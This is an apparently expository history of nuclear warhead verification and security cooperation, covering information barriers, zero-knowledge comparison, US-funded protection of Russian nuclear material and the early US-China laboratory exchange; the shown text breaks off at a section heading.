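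The only property of the device in the formula is its yield. In practice the visitors also had to look at the outside of the device's canister, because a long or oddly shaped canister distorts the shock wave. The method still reveals less than radiochemistry, which determines the yield from radioactive debris. The debris also holds clues to the design, which is one reason governments do not usually consider radiochemistry for treaties.

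A less obvious problem was that the long cable next to the nuclear explosion acted as an antenna for its electromagnetic pulse. Anyone who analyzed that pulse in detail could learn sensitive facts about the device's design and performance. The American recorder used the pulse only to mark the moment of the explosion, and its designers built it to avoid measuring the sensitive part. Lamb noted that the United States could insist on the same for Soviet equipment in Nevada, and that the two sides could require metal enclosures to keep stray signals away from the recorders. An index of American files at the National Archives lists a "Preliminary Evaluation of Anti-Intrusion Device" among the papers that the Americans gave to the Soviet team.

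The two sides relied on a 105-page agreement and physical security as well as the instruments. In Nevada, guards fenced off the cables between the Soviet equipment and the device and put up signs warning of deadly force. At Semipalatinsk, Soviet inspectors searched American crates and found tools, wire, and samples of soil and rock from the test site. American officials called the incident a misunderstanding, and the State Department said the three Americans involved would not return for the explosion.

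The first results were awkward for the Americans. According to press reports that Lamb cites, the designers expected about 140 kilotons from Kearsarge, and the American seismic network's estimate was about the same. The two American cable measurements gave slightly above 150 and slightly above 160. If the true yield was 140 and the cable method was as accurate as the State Department said, the chance of two such high readings was about one in 300. Lamb also thought that seismology, once calibrated at Soviet sites, could match the accuracy expected of the cables there. Seismology, the less intrusive method, may therefore have been good enough, at least for large tests.

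But the experiment did get the treaty ratified. A new protocol gave each side the right to measure the shock wave at any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. That right applied only to tests held at least 200 days after the treaty took effect in December 1990. The Soviet Union had held its last test that October, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under the treaty. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

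### The Black Sea measurement

Unlike a device destroyed in a test explosion, a stored warhead keeps emitting radiation that anyone nearby can analyze. On July 5, 1989, the Soviet government let American physicists do this aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, organized the team and recruited most of its physicists from universities. The team wanted to find out whether inspectors could tell if a ship carried nuclear cruise missiles. The US government had argued that nobody could verify limits on such missiles.

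Steve Fetter, one of the physicists, recalls in Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History* that Soviet weapon scientists disapproved of the measurement but Mikhail Gorbachev overruled them. He remembers a five-minute limit, although the published measurement took about ten minutes.

The physicists placed a germanium detector on a missile launcher, directly above the warhead. Every radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a good detector produces a graph with peaks for each isotope. Peaks from uranium-235 and plutonium-239 confirmed that a nuclear warhead was there.

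The same graph, recorded in ten minutes beside one warhead, also gave outsiders information that nobody had agreed to seek, including a fact about how the Soviet Union supplied its whole weapons industry. It contained a peak from uranium-232, an isotope whose presence shows that some of the uranium had once been exposed to neutrons. Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, concluded that the Soviet Union must have recycled uranium from its production reactors into weapons. They also drew conclusions about the uranium's enrichment and the shielding around it.

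Fetter and von Hippel judged that the measurement revealed no sensitive design information. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, make the slightly weaker claim that such inspections reveal no detailed information about the design. British weapon scientists, who had measured several of their own warheads, were more worried than the Americans. They reported in 2003 that it might be possible to work out design information from raw radiation data. The two judgments are compatible, because the British scientists used a range of techniques under laboratory conditions, while the Americans had a few minutes on top of a launcher. The British warning is the better guide for a treaty, which would involve many readings of many warheads.

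A cruder Soviet instrument may have been better for detecting a warhead without revealing its design. A team from the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow flew neutron counters past the ship in a helicopter and detected the warhead from up to 76 meters away. A neutron count is a single number, so it reveals much less than a graph with many peaks. It is also easier to fake, since other objects emit neutrons too.

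### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began looking for a way to keep the detailed measurement and hide the graph. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The two governments wanted it to confirm that plutonium from their dismantled warheads would never go back into weapons. Melting the plutonium into plain shapes first might have taken decades, so the inspectors had to measure weapon parts that were still secret.

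Thomas Shea ran the IAEA's office for this project, the Trilateral Initiative. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, writes that the experts considered every possible way to measure the material and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on attribute measurement, in which a machine checks whether an object has a few agreed properties:

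1. The host places a closed container in a shielded measuring system.
2. A gamma-ray detector identifies the isotopes inside, and a neutron counter helps to determine the mass of plutonium.
3. A sealed processor compares the readings with agreed, unclassified reference values.
4. For each property the inspector gets only a pass or a fail, which a green or red light can show.
5. If anyone opens the system, a "security watchdog" disables it.

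The parties agreed on three attributes. Plutonium had to be present, it had to contain no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, and its mass had to exceed a minimum that they would set for each facility. The second attribute separates weapons-grade plutonium from the plutonium in ordinary spent reactor fuel. From a pass on the third, the inspector learns that the container holds more than the minimum, but not how much more. If a container passed, inspectors would seal it and follow it to a plant that converted the plutonium to an unclassified form, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna research center VCDNP.

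A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass all three tests. This did not matter much for the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to lock up plutonium whether it was a lump or a weapon part. But it meant the machine could not confirm that a state had taken apart a warhead. The working group had considered checking whether the parts came from warheads, but rejected such checks as too great a security risk.

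### Certification and authentication

The host worries that the equipment contains a hidden transmitter or memory chip that would carry the raw data out, and its check for this is called certification. The inspector's check is called authentication, and it looks for a hidden switch that would turn the light green whatever is in the container.

Each check makes the other harder. Inspectors would normally like to bring their own machine and take it home afterward to examine it, but a host will not let a machine leave once it has measured a secret. If the machine stays, the host's engineers have unsupervised access to it. Under the Trilateral Initiative, the host country also had to manufacture the equipment. Shea called authentication the "most challenging IAEA task".

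One partial answer was to test the machine on reference samples that should pass and others that should fail. This catches a faulty machine or a crude fake that always shows green, but not a machine that works properly until somebody sends it a secret signal.

The working group preferred to have the host build several copies of the machine. The IAEA would take one away to examine and keep the others under seal. If the agency chooses the copy, the host cannot know in advance which one that will be, so rigging any of them is risky. Alternatively, the IAEA could have built the machine and the states could have reviewed it, but a review might have taken 18 months.

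Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, describe a similar scheme with the roles reversed. The inspecting side supplies n copies of a machine, and the host takes all but two apart. They put the chance of missing a malicious substitution at 2/(n(n − 1)), or about 2 percent with ten copies. This figure applies if the trick needs both remaining machines to be rigged. If one rigged machine is enough, the chance of missing it with ten copies is 20 percent, and the host would need many more copies to feel safe.

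The Initiative ended in 2002, after nearly 200 meetings. Its working group reported finding no technical obstacle, although the three parties had not settled how to authenticate the equipment or what to do if an object failed. The United States planned to submit whole weapon parts, whereas Russia wanted to melt its parts into two-kilogram balls first. New governments in both countries had lost interest, and Shea later summed up their decision as "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists kept working on a prototype and demonstrated it in 2009.

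### How much yes-or-no answers can reveal

A barrier that releases only yes or no can still leak a secret if the inspector chooses the questions, as the French did when they asked American advisers about French warhead plans. Suppose an inspector knows only that an object contains between 0 and 8 kilograms of some material, a hypothetical range. The barrier reports whether the mass is above a threshold, which the inspector may change between measurements.

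The inspector first asks whether the mass is above 4 kilograms. If the answer is yes, the next threshold is 6 kilograms. If the answer is then no, the mass lies between 4 and 6 kilograms, and the inspector asks about 5. Each answer halves the range, so after n answers the remaining range is

8 / 2^n kilograms

After three answers, the range of possible masses is 1 kilogram wide, and after seven it is about 60 grams wide. The inspector now knows the mass to within about 1 percent of the original range, even though the machine has never displayed it.

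A fixed threshold prevents this search. If the parties agree on 2 kilograms and nobody can change it, measuring the same object again gives the same answer. The host can also choose a threshold far below the true mass, so a pass reveals very little.

Repeated measurements can still reveal information about an object's mass if it is close to the threshold. Instruments are noisy, so an object slightly above 2 kilograms would sometimes fail. An inspector who saw it pass 60 times out of 100 could infer that its mass was only just above 2 kilograms. The parties therefore need to limit the number of measurements as well as fix the threshold.

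### Template matching and zero-knowledge measurement

Attributes work less well for counting real warheads. A list of attributes strict enough to exclude a lump of plutonium has to describe a real warhead, so the list may be secret, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out. Template matching needs no list, because inspectors accept one warhead as a reference and check whether every other object gives the same reading.

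The reference warhead has to be genuine, or the host could pass off fake warheads by comparing them with a fake reference. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes that inspectors make a surprise visit and pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile. A state that relies on its missiles to deter attack would be unlikely to fill them with dummies. The argument is sensible, but the inspectors would still have to keep track of that warhead from the missile to the measuring room.

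An ordinary template system also has to store the reference reading, which is the kind of secret that the Black Sea measurement exposed. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording that secret. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, compares the procedure to laying a photographic positive over a negative, which produces a flat gray if the two match.

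In the proposal, a beam of neutrons passes through the object and hits a row of detectors behind it. Suppose each detector would count 1,000 neutrons if nothing stood in the way (again, the numbers are invented). A detector behind one part of the reference warhead counts only 300, and a detector behind another part counts 600. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads the first detector with 700 counts and the second with 400. A genuine warhead placed in the beam then brings both detectors to 1,000. The inspector knew this number beforehand and so learns only that the objects match. A fake with a different structure produces some other total in at least one detector.

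The host could try to cheat by preparing a false set of detectors to go with a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns the sets of detectors to the objects, including the reference warhead.

Random variation in the counts could also reveal the secret. Neutron counts vary around their average, and they vary more when the average is larger. If the host preloaded exactly 700 counts each time, only the remaining 300 would vary, and an inspector who saw many results could work out the 300 from the size of the variation. The preloaded counts therefore have to vary as real neutron counts do, so that the total varies as it would with no object in the beam.

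In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on patterns of aluminum and steel cubes under a black box. Their detectors contained tiny droplets that turned into visible bubbles when hit by neutrons, so there were no electronics to tamper with. Using seven detectors, they compared the reference pattern with one identical object and four altered ones. The identical object matched, and the method could tell significantly different objects apart.

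They also calculated that with ten objects and a 10 percent chance of missing a mismatch in any one test, a host using the best cheating strategy would escape detection 19 percent of the time. Repeating the test lowers this figure.

The protection works only if the host follows the rules. A fake leaves a pattern in the detectors that may reveal something about the objects, and Philippe and colleagues consider this a possible deterrent to cheating. But a pattern would also appear if an honest host calibrated the detectors badly. The experiment also used only one neutron energy and one viewing angle, but a real inspection would need several to catch a well-made fake.

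### The British and Norwegian trials

Even a good machine is useful only if inspectors can operate it inside a guarded weapons plant. Britain and Norway began practicing such inspections in 2007. Persbo and Bjørningstad (2008), who both took part, connect the project with growing support at the time for nuclear disarmament. Norway has no nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars it from acquiring them, so the British could not show the Norwegians anything secret about a warhead.

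Britain and Norway avoided the problem by reversing roles. In an exercise in Norway in June 2009, the Norwegians played an invented nuclear-armed state that was dismantling a bomb, and the British played inspectors from an invented state without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. British and Norwegian engineers jointly developed an information barrier that checked for the gamma rays of cobalt-60 and showed a green or red light. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how the hosts could admit foreign inspectors to a sensitive site.

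As with the monitoring devices for Russian warheads, joint development meant that neither side had to accept a finished device from the other. It did not settle whether the device used in an inspection matched the design. The trials used cobalt-60, which is easy to identify and has no secret properties, so they tested procedures better than they tested whether an information barrier can recognize a warhead.

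### The analog barrier of 2026

Authentication has become harder as electronics have improved. A modern chip contains millions of transistors too small for X-ray inspection, so nobody can be sure that it does only what it is supposed to do. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger. Kowitt and colleagues eliminated the computer.

Their barrier consists of about 500 ordinary electronic components, such as resistors and simple transistors, that an inspector can X-ray or cut open one at a time. It contains no software. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at particular energies, and neutrons of different energies take different times to reach the detector. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive in agreed time windows and displays the count on a row of lights. The raw signal, which could contain secrets, passes through only 15 of the components.

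The test used highly enriched uranium in place of a genuine weapon part and depleted uranium in place of a fake. The team counted neutrons in two windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one where neither kind of uranium does, and divided the first count by the second. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference of six times the statistical uncertainty, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness was also in the beam so that an inspector could not work out the object's composition from the ratio.

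A second experiment shows why the settings must stay fixed. Kowitt and colleagues moved a narrow window step by step across an energy range where tungsten absorbs neutrons, to show that the circuit was precise enough for more detailed inspections. The counts traced the full shape of the absorption curve. An inspector who could move the window freely during a real inspection could recover part of the graph that the barrier is supposed to hide, although the foil would still disguise it.

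Even with the analog circuit, someone could still swap a component in the factory or in transit, and the detector, cables and neutron source need authentication too. The neutron source's output varied by more than 15 percent on one day, and the main result comes from two steadier days. The team has not yet tested plutonium, or fakes with the right material in the wrong shape.

Other recent work deals with records instead of radiation. Judging by its title, the 2025 paper *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* applies cryptography to the information that states exchange about their warheads. Such methods could protect an inventory, but somebody would still have to check that the objects in it were real.

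### What treaties have used

Inspectors under the START treaties between Washington and Moscow used neutron detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear. This is much easier than confirming that an object is a warhead, because a non-nuclear object has no warhead secrets to reveal. The treaties relied on counts of missiles and bombers, so nobody had to identify a warhead from its radiation.

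No state has yet tried to prove to a treaty partner that it has dismantled a nuclear weapon, according to Kowitt and colleagues. Information barriers for warheads have therefore worked in laboratories and exercises, but have never been tested against a government with a strong reason to cheat. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Two months later, VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) reported on a workshop where participants practiced negotiating warhead verification in a tabletop exercise.

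## Protecting nuclear material and buildings in Russia

Much of what protects a warhead or a stock of plutonium is outside it. A fence, like the monitoring devices on Russian warhead containers, works regardless of what is inside. On that reasoning, the United States spent more than two decades paying for fences, locks, sensors, railcars and inventories in Russia. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, followed the work closely, so the public record includes failures as well as successes. Several of the failures occurred because choosing the right protection requires knowing something about what is being protected.

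### Nunn–Lugar blankets and railcars

Congress created the Nunn–Lugar program, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, in 1991 to help Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan secure former Soviet weapons. The Department of Defense ran it, working mainly with Russian ministries.

Armored blankets, which shield warheads from gunfire, were among the first items. A photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* shows engineers at a Sandia live-fire range in May 1992, showing Russian officials where a bullet had hit a Kevlar blanket without going through. The maker of such a blanket needs to know little about the warhead beyond its outside dimensions.

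Securing trains was a bigger job, because warheads are highly vulnerable to theft while moving. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), the Pentagon paid to maintain 200 secure railcars for warheads and supplied 15 armored cars for their guards. It also provided containers that resist small-arms fire and paid the railway's charges for hauling warheads to dismantlement sites. This had cost more than $125 million by the end of fiscal year 2006.

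Official work on nuclear material went much more slowly. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist who helped shape the early cooperation, calls its pace "glacial". He explains that the Soviet security system had existed mainly to keep out American spies. Russian security managers now had to accept that letting Americans into their most sensitive buildings could make those buildings safer.

### The lab-to-lab program

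Hecker took a different approach, persuading Energy Secretary James Watkins in early December 1991 to let American weapons scientists talk to their Russian counterparts. By February 1992 the directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories were visiting each other. They started with basic physics, such as extremely strong magnetic fields. In January 1993 the directors signed an agreement that extended the work to the safety and security of nuclear material, as Roth recounts in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (2016).

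The first contracts for protecting material followed in June 1994. Two early projects, described in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials*, did much to spread the method. One improved Building 116 at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. In the other, the weapons institute at Sarov developed a model security system and in spring 1995 showed it to people from many other Russian nuclear sites. These visitors had more reason to trust Russian weapon scientists than Americans. The American laboratories tried a similar demonstration in Beijing in 1998.

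Under Nunn–Lugar, one government supplied goods and services to another. In the lab-to-lab program, an American laboratory signed a contract directly with a Russian institute, and engineers from both designed and installed the system together. The Russian engineers were paid for their work and came to understand the equipment they would run. In 1995 the Department of Energy took the lead on protecting nuclear material and expanded these first projects into a nationwide program, still working through contracts between laboratories and sites.

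### From the perimeter to the inventory at Obninsk

To prevent theft, Soviet nuclear sites had relied on watching workers closely and punishing offenders severely. After 1991, surveillance weakened and wages arrived late. One or two people could carry off weapons-usable material, which is only weakly radioactive, and few sites had modern equipment to detect a theft.

The Institute of Physics and Power Engineering in Obninsk, southwest of Moscow, had about 5,000 employees and several metric tons of weapons-usable material. American teams began installing equipment there in September 1994. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) describes what they did at Obninsk and what the program normally installed. Together these amount to the following steps:

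1. **Reduce the number of buildings to guard.** Obninsk moved its weapons-usable material from 22 buildings into 7.
2. **Block the easy ways in.** Workers bricked up windows and fitted vault doors and strong locks.
3. **Control who enters.** A badge system admits only authorized people, and nobody handles material alone.
4. **Detect intruders and thieves.** Cameras and motion sensors report to a central alarm station, and radiation monitors at the exits scan people and vehicles.
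5. **Seal what nobody is using.** Obninsk put rarely used material into sealed containers. Staff can then check an unbroken seal and a bar code instead of measuring the contents again.
6. **Measure the rest and compare it with the books.** Staff record the type, amount and location of the material in a computer database.

The second step and parts of the third were part of what the Department of Energy called rapid upgrades, which took 6 to 12 months. Most of the electronics and the computerized accounting came in a second stage, which usually took another 18 to 24 months.

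The last step rests on a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 4,000 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150 (invented numbers). It should have 4,050 kilograms. If it measures 4,046, that is 4 kilograms less than expected, but a measurement error of only 0.2 percent would amount to about 8 kilograms. GAO uses 8 kilograms as the amount of plutonium a terrorist group would need for a bomb. A large plant therefore cannot rely on its accounting records alone to notice a theft, and also needs the seals, guards and cameras.

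Some of the best protection was simple. At Mayak, a major plutonium producer in the Urals, the program laid one-ton interlocking concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. A thief would have to move a block before touching a container, which would give guards time to arrive.

Protection at the edge of a site reveals the least about the site, but it is often the least effective. The program's guidelines called for equipment close to the material, because a thief who gets past a distant fence, or already works inside it, meets no further obstacle. At the Petersburg Nuclear Physics Institute and the Bochvar Institute in Moscow, the first systems were installed around the edge of the site. A panel of American laboratory experts judged that these systems did not meet the program's criteria for reducing risk, and the teams had to correct them.

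The guidelines also required stronger protection for material that is easier to turn into a bomb, so teams following them had to find out what kind of material each building held. Russian officials might regard that information as secret.

### The size of the program

In 2001 the Department of Energy counted 603 metric tons of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium at risk of theft, in 252 buildings at 40 Russian sites. By then it had spent $557.9 million in Russia. By the end of fiscal year 2006 it had spent about $1.3 billion on securing nuclear material, including $131.5 million outside Russia. The Departments of Energy and Defense had spent about another $920 million on securing warheads, which paid for the railcars and for better security at 62 warhead sites.

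Progress was much slower in the weapons complex, the closed cities where Russia makes warheads and keeps most of its material. The table combines figures from the 2001 and 2007 audits with GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003):

| Date | Metric tons with at least some new protection | Weapons-complex buildings with all planned upgrades | Weapons-complex buildings closed to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
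| February 2001 | 192 | 9 of 127 | 93 |
| January 2003 | 228 | 14 of 133 | 98 |
| September 2006 | About 300 | 41 of 124 | Few in the agreed plan, which left out two warhead plants |

The figures are not perfectly comparable, because the department changed how it counted buildings and the 300 tons include material in other former Soviet countries. In 2006, the department reported 92 weapons-complex buildings as "secured", although 51 of them still lacked planned upgrades. GAO called this potentially misleading. Most measures against theft by employees, whom the department considered the greatest threat, came in the second stage.

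### Paying for work that Americans could not see

Russia kept Americans out of weapons-complex buildings, citing national security and its law on state secrets. Its caution is understandable, because a visitor to a warhead plant could learn something from the containers, the tools and the pace of work without seeing a warhead.

The Department of Energy wanted its teams inside Russian sites to confirm what material was there, design protection to suit it, check that the equipment was in place and make sure that people used it properly. In January 2000 the department agreed to accept other evidence where a site refused entry. A contract could require photographs and videotapes from before and after the work, a visit by one member of the American team, and a written certificate from the site's director. The department would pay only after it received the evidence named in the contract.

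This approach worked fairly well with the Russian Navy. By January 2001, American teams had entered seven of its warhead sites. At others, they drove past or walked up to the perimeter, then relied on photographs and the Navy's written assurances. Two years later, they had improved 33 naval sites and visited 24 of them, some as many as four times. These visits let them compare a large sample of the work with the paperwork.

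The Navy had its own condition, which was that the Americans keep the work secret. Byron Gardner, who led the American side, recalled in Hecker's history that his team could not tell colleagues at the laboratories, or anyone in Washington outside the program, what it was doing. Roth quotes him as saying of the Russian information that it was not classified but that the team protected it as if it were.

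The Pentagon had less success with the Russian Defense Ministry's 12th Main Directorate. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometers of fencing and began delivering it in 1997. By spring 2002 the Russians reported that they had put up 42 kilometers, but would not say where. They lacked the money to install the rest, which would cost about $1 million a kilometer, and the Pentagon would not pay for work at sites it could not visit. American officials suggested that the Russian Navy may have been more open because the Department of Energy sent civilians, while the Pentagon sent military personnel.

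Other projects failed in different ways. The Department of Energy spent about $1 million on a building at Snezhinsk that no American had entered. At Sarov, it gave Russian staff equipment to install in closed buildings, but its experts still rated the risk of theft as high. At Seversk, a plutonium site in Siberia also known as Tomsk-7, a team installed equipment without verifying what it was protecting, and the material was of little use to a bomb maker.

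Photographs could have revealed the missing fence, but the team at Seversk could not have learned from them that it was guarding the wrong material. Photographs are also poor evidence of how people behave. At two sites that GAO auditors visited, they would have shown equipment in good order. But employees at one site left the gate to the central storage building open all day to avoid working its combination locks, and guards at the other ignored the metal detectors that the auditors set off.

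A few compromises opened more buildings to the department. At Snezhinsk, its staff could enter only some rooms of one building, so they used video and photographs to look for weaknesses in the rest. Later agreements allowed remote video monitoring. By 2007 the department had permission to enter almost all the buildings in its joint plan with Rosatom, the successor to Russia's atomic energy ministry.

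The plan left out two plants where Russia assembles and takes apart its warheads. The Department of Energy believed they held hundreds of metric tons of weapons-usable material, possibly more than all the buildings it had finished securing. In November 2004 the department showed senior Russian officials around Pantex, the only American plant of this kind. Rosatom did not return the invitation. It also turned down help that required no access, such as fences and locks, and told the department it was not interested in cooperating at these plants.

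### Criticisms of the program

American aid may have freed Russian money for weapons, but only if Russia would otherwise have paid for the security itself. In the 1990s it probably would not have, because the Ministry of Defense could not even afford to install fencing it had received for free, and left it in storage. The concern became more plausible as the Russian economy recovered. By September 2006, Rosatom's deputy head was saying that Russia no longer needed American assistance.

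American officials worried more about helping Russian forces directly. In January 2003, new guidelines barred most help to sites that support deployed nuclear weapons, such as piers for missile submarines. The Department of Energy had already improved security at 24 such sites for the Russian Navy and had to drop further work at many of them. The guidelines reduced the risk of assisting a rival's military but left some warheads less well protected. The department could buy helmets, radios and bulletproof vests for guards at nuclear material sites, but it could not buy them weapons or ammunition or pay their salaries.

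The aid also gave sites a reason to keep dangerous material. The United States wanted to dilute some highly enriched uranium until it was useless for weapons, but the institute doing the work had trouble getting enough of it. Other sites believed they would receive more American money if they kept their uranium. Their staff also risked losing the higher pay and early retirement that came with handling it. By December 2000 the effort had diluted about 1.6 metric tons but had not cleared any building of the material.

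A more serious worry was that the improvements would not last. At one facility, the Americans finished their work in 1998 and could not return until 2002. By then the equipment was in such bad repair that fixing it cost about $800,000. The department had also developed a camera system that would let Russian officials check whether guards were at their posts and following procedures. Rosatom refused to have it at its sites, and 367 cameras the department had already bought went into storage.

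Later ratings were more encouraging. American teams rated 25 sites on seven aspects of their ability to maintain security, such as training, repairs and testing. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) compared the last ratings, mostly made between 2012 and 2014, with those GAO had reported in 2010. High ratings had increased by about half, and low ratings had fallen by about half. Many sites still had low ratings, however, and outside experts thought Russian managers would maintain their defenses against intruders but neglect the threat from their own employees.

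### Hecker's verdict

In the epilogue to his 2016 history, Hecker writes that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. Nobody stole or sold a weapon, there was no serious nuclear accident, and Russia lost very little material or expertise. He credits this largely to the scientists and engineers on both sides, who understood the dangers better than anyone and worked on them together.

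The record of thefts is less certain than this suggests, because a site that has never measured its inventory carefully may not know that something is gone. American intelligence analysts wrote in an early-2000s *Annual Report to Congress* that they were concerned about how much material could have been diverted over the previous ten years. In January 2007 news media reported that Georgia had caught a Russian citizen trying to sell about 100 grams of highly enriched uranium. That is far less than a bomb requires, but it had escaped official control.

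If there was no disaster, the program may not have been the reason. In January 2003, 62 percent of Russia's weapons-usable material still had no American-funded protection, and the two warhead plants never received any through the program. No known catastrophe followed at those places either, so closed cities, Russian guards and luck must explain part of the outcome.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that the program made theft harder in the buildings it reached, and it very probably did. The panel of American experts had reviewed work at 30 sites by September 2000 and judged that it was reducing the risk of theft at 22 of them. The panel generally relied on documents and interviews, but GAO auditors saw working vaults, alarms and seals at several sites. Nobody can say how many thefts the program prevented.

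### The end of cooperation

In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the Nunn–Lugar agreement on its existing terms, and the agreement expired in June 2013. Work on nuclear material continued under another treaty framework, and Russia and the United States signed a new agreement on nuclear research in September 2013.

During the Ukraine crisis in 2014, the United States ended cooperation on nuclear energy, and in December Russia ended nearly all cooperation on nuclear security. The cutoff left some projects unfinished, including several kilometers of fencing at one site. At another, the Americans had set aside $1 million to move the guards closer to the material and $300,000 for new alarm software, but the Russians never signed the contracts. In 2016 Russia also suspended the research agreement and a separate deal to dispose of surplus plutonium. Roth considers the practical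 effect of these suspensions negligible, because little work was going on under either agreement.

Ukraine was only part of the reason for the break. By then, as Hecker describes it, each government wanted only half of the old program. Washington wanted to continue the security work but withheld approval for joint science and nuclear energy projects. Moscow wanted those projects but no longer wanted foreigners working on its own security. Each treated the part the other wanted as a favor. The laboratories had instead started with science that interested both sides and moved on to security once they knew each other.

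American law has since made a restart difficult. Beginning with fiscal year 2015, Congress largely prohibited the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency from paying for new work in Russia. The energy secretary may waive the ban, but since fiscal year 2017 only to address an urgent nuclear threat in Russia, and only if the secretaries of defense and state agree. No energy secretary had waived it by 2020. A little technical work with Russia's civilian nuclear regulator continued after the break and contributed to 11 regulations.

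Much of what remains in 2026 is in Russian hands, in the form of equipment, trained staff, and rules written partly with American money. Outsiders find it hard to judge how well it all works. When GAO examined this in 2020, the latest direct American assessments of the 25 sites were mostly from 2014 or earlier. Project teams were already worried at that time that the first cameras and monitors had become obsolete.

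## The US–China weapons laboratory exchange and the accusation of leaked secrets

In Russia, the United States paid for fences and alarms at sites that Americans could not always enter. In China in the 1990s, it sent no money and relied on officials to review contacts in advance and decide who could meet, where, and what they could discuss.

Outsiders can inspect a physical barrier more easily than they can check what two scientists said to each other over dinner. Control by review therefore has to protect secrets and also convince outsiders that it has done so. The exchange with China probably protected the secrets, but it did not convince Congress that it had.

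### Harold Agnew at Lop Nur

Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces the first contact between the two countries' weapons scientists to a banquet in Washington in January 1979. Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, sat down with a Chinese physicist he knew as K. C. Wang. When Wang asked about his interests, Agnew answered "defense science". He did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first atomic bomb.

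Agnew then received an invitation to China through Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with little-known ties to the weapons program. Agnew left Los Alamos later that year and traveled as a private citizen. He insisted on seeing Lop Nur, the nuclear test site in northwestern China, and became its first Western visitor. Hecker dates this visit to 1980 in one passage and 1982 in another. He may be describing two trips, because Agnew first lectured at Fudan and Yang then invited him back.

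Agnew's hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take home pieces of drilled rock. Los Alamos analyzed the rock to learn how well the ground there transmits the shock of an explosion. The Chinese asked him many questions about American weapons, and he said he told them very little. They also asked for American help with the coded weapon locks known as PALs.

Agnew took the request to Washington, where Department of Energy officials refused it, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Agnew thought the refusal very shortsighted. The treaty was a weak reason, because China is a nuclear power under its terms. The American ban on sharing Restricted Data was a more serious obstacle, as was the lack of working relationships, which Ding emphasizes.

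### From visits to a program

Visits continued through the 1980s without a formal program. In June 1988 Yang brought five scientists to Los Alamos from the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. One of them was Yu Min, often called the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. In June 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and several CAEP sites. Two were weapon scientists, and the other three had ties to foreign intelligence analysis. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew their backgrounds and still gave them extraordinary access.

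In February 1994, General Qian Shaojun, a senior official of the military commission that oversaw CAEP, visited the three American weapons laboratories with Hu Side, who soon became CAEP's director. They asked to see the Nevada test site in return for the American visit to Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused. Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, went to China in March. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian laboratory near Beijing, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent".

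In a paper for the Department of Energy that May, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had put reliability first and depended on careful handling for safety. Chinese warheads apparently were not one-point safe and seemed to lack insensitive high explosive, which left them more vulnerable to accidents. When Hecker returned in October, his hosts said they were particularly interested in working on weapon safety.

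China's test program shows why warhead safety was a difficult subject to share. Chinese designers told an American visitor that they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety before China signed the planned test ban. That same week, CAEP exploded a device at Lop Nur without telling its guests. According to a 2025 history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, that test demonstrated principles for advanced warheads that later allowed China to put several on one missile. China did test insensitive high explosive in July 1996, so safety was a real aim but far from the only one. American advice on safety might have made one of China's safety tests unnecessary, and the designers could have used that test to make warheads smaller instead.

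Hecker recommended starting with basic science, civilian work for defense laboratories, the protection of nuclear material, and weapon safety. The State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, which left out warhead safety. Officials worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to nuclear and missile programs in Pakistan and North Korea.

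### Rules for the exchange

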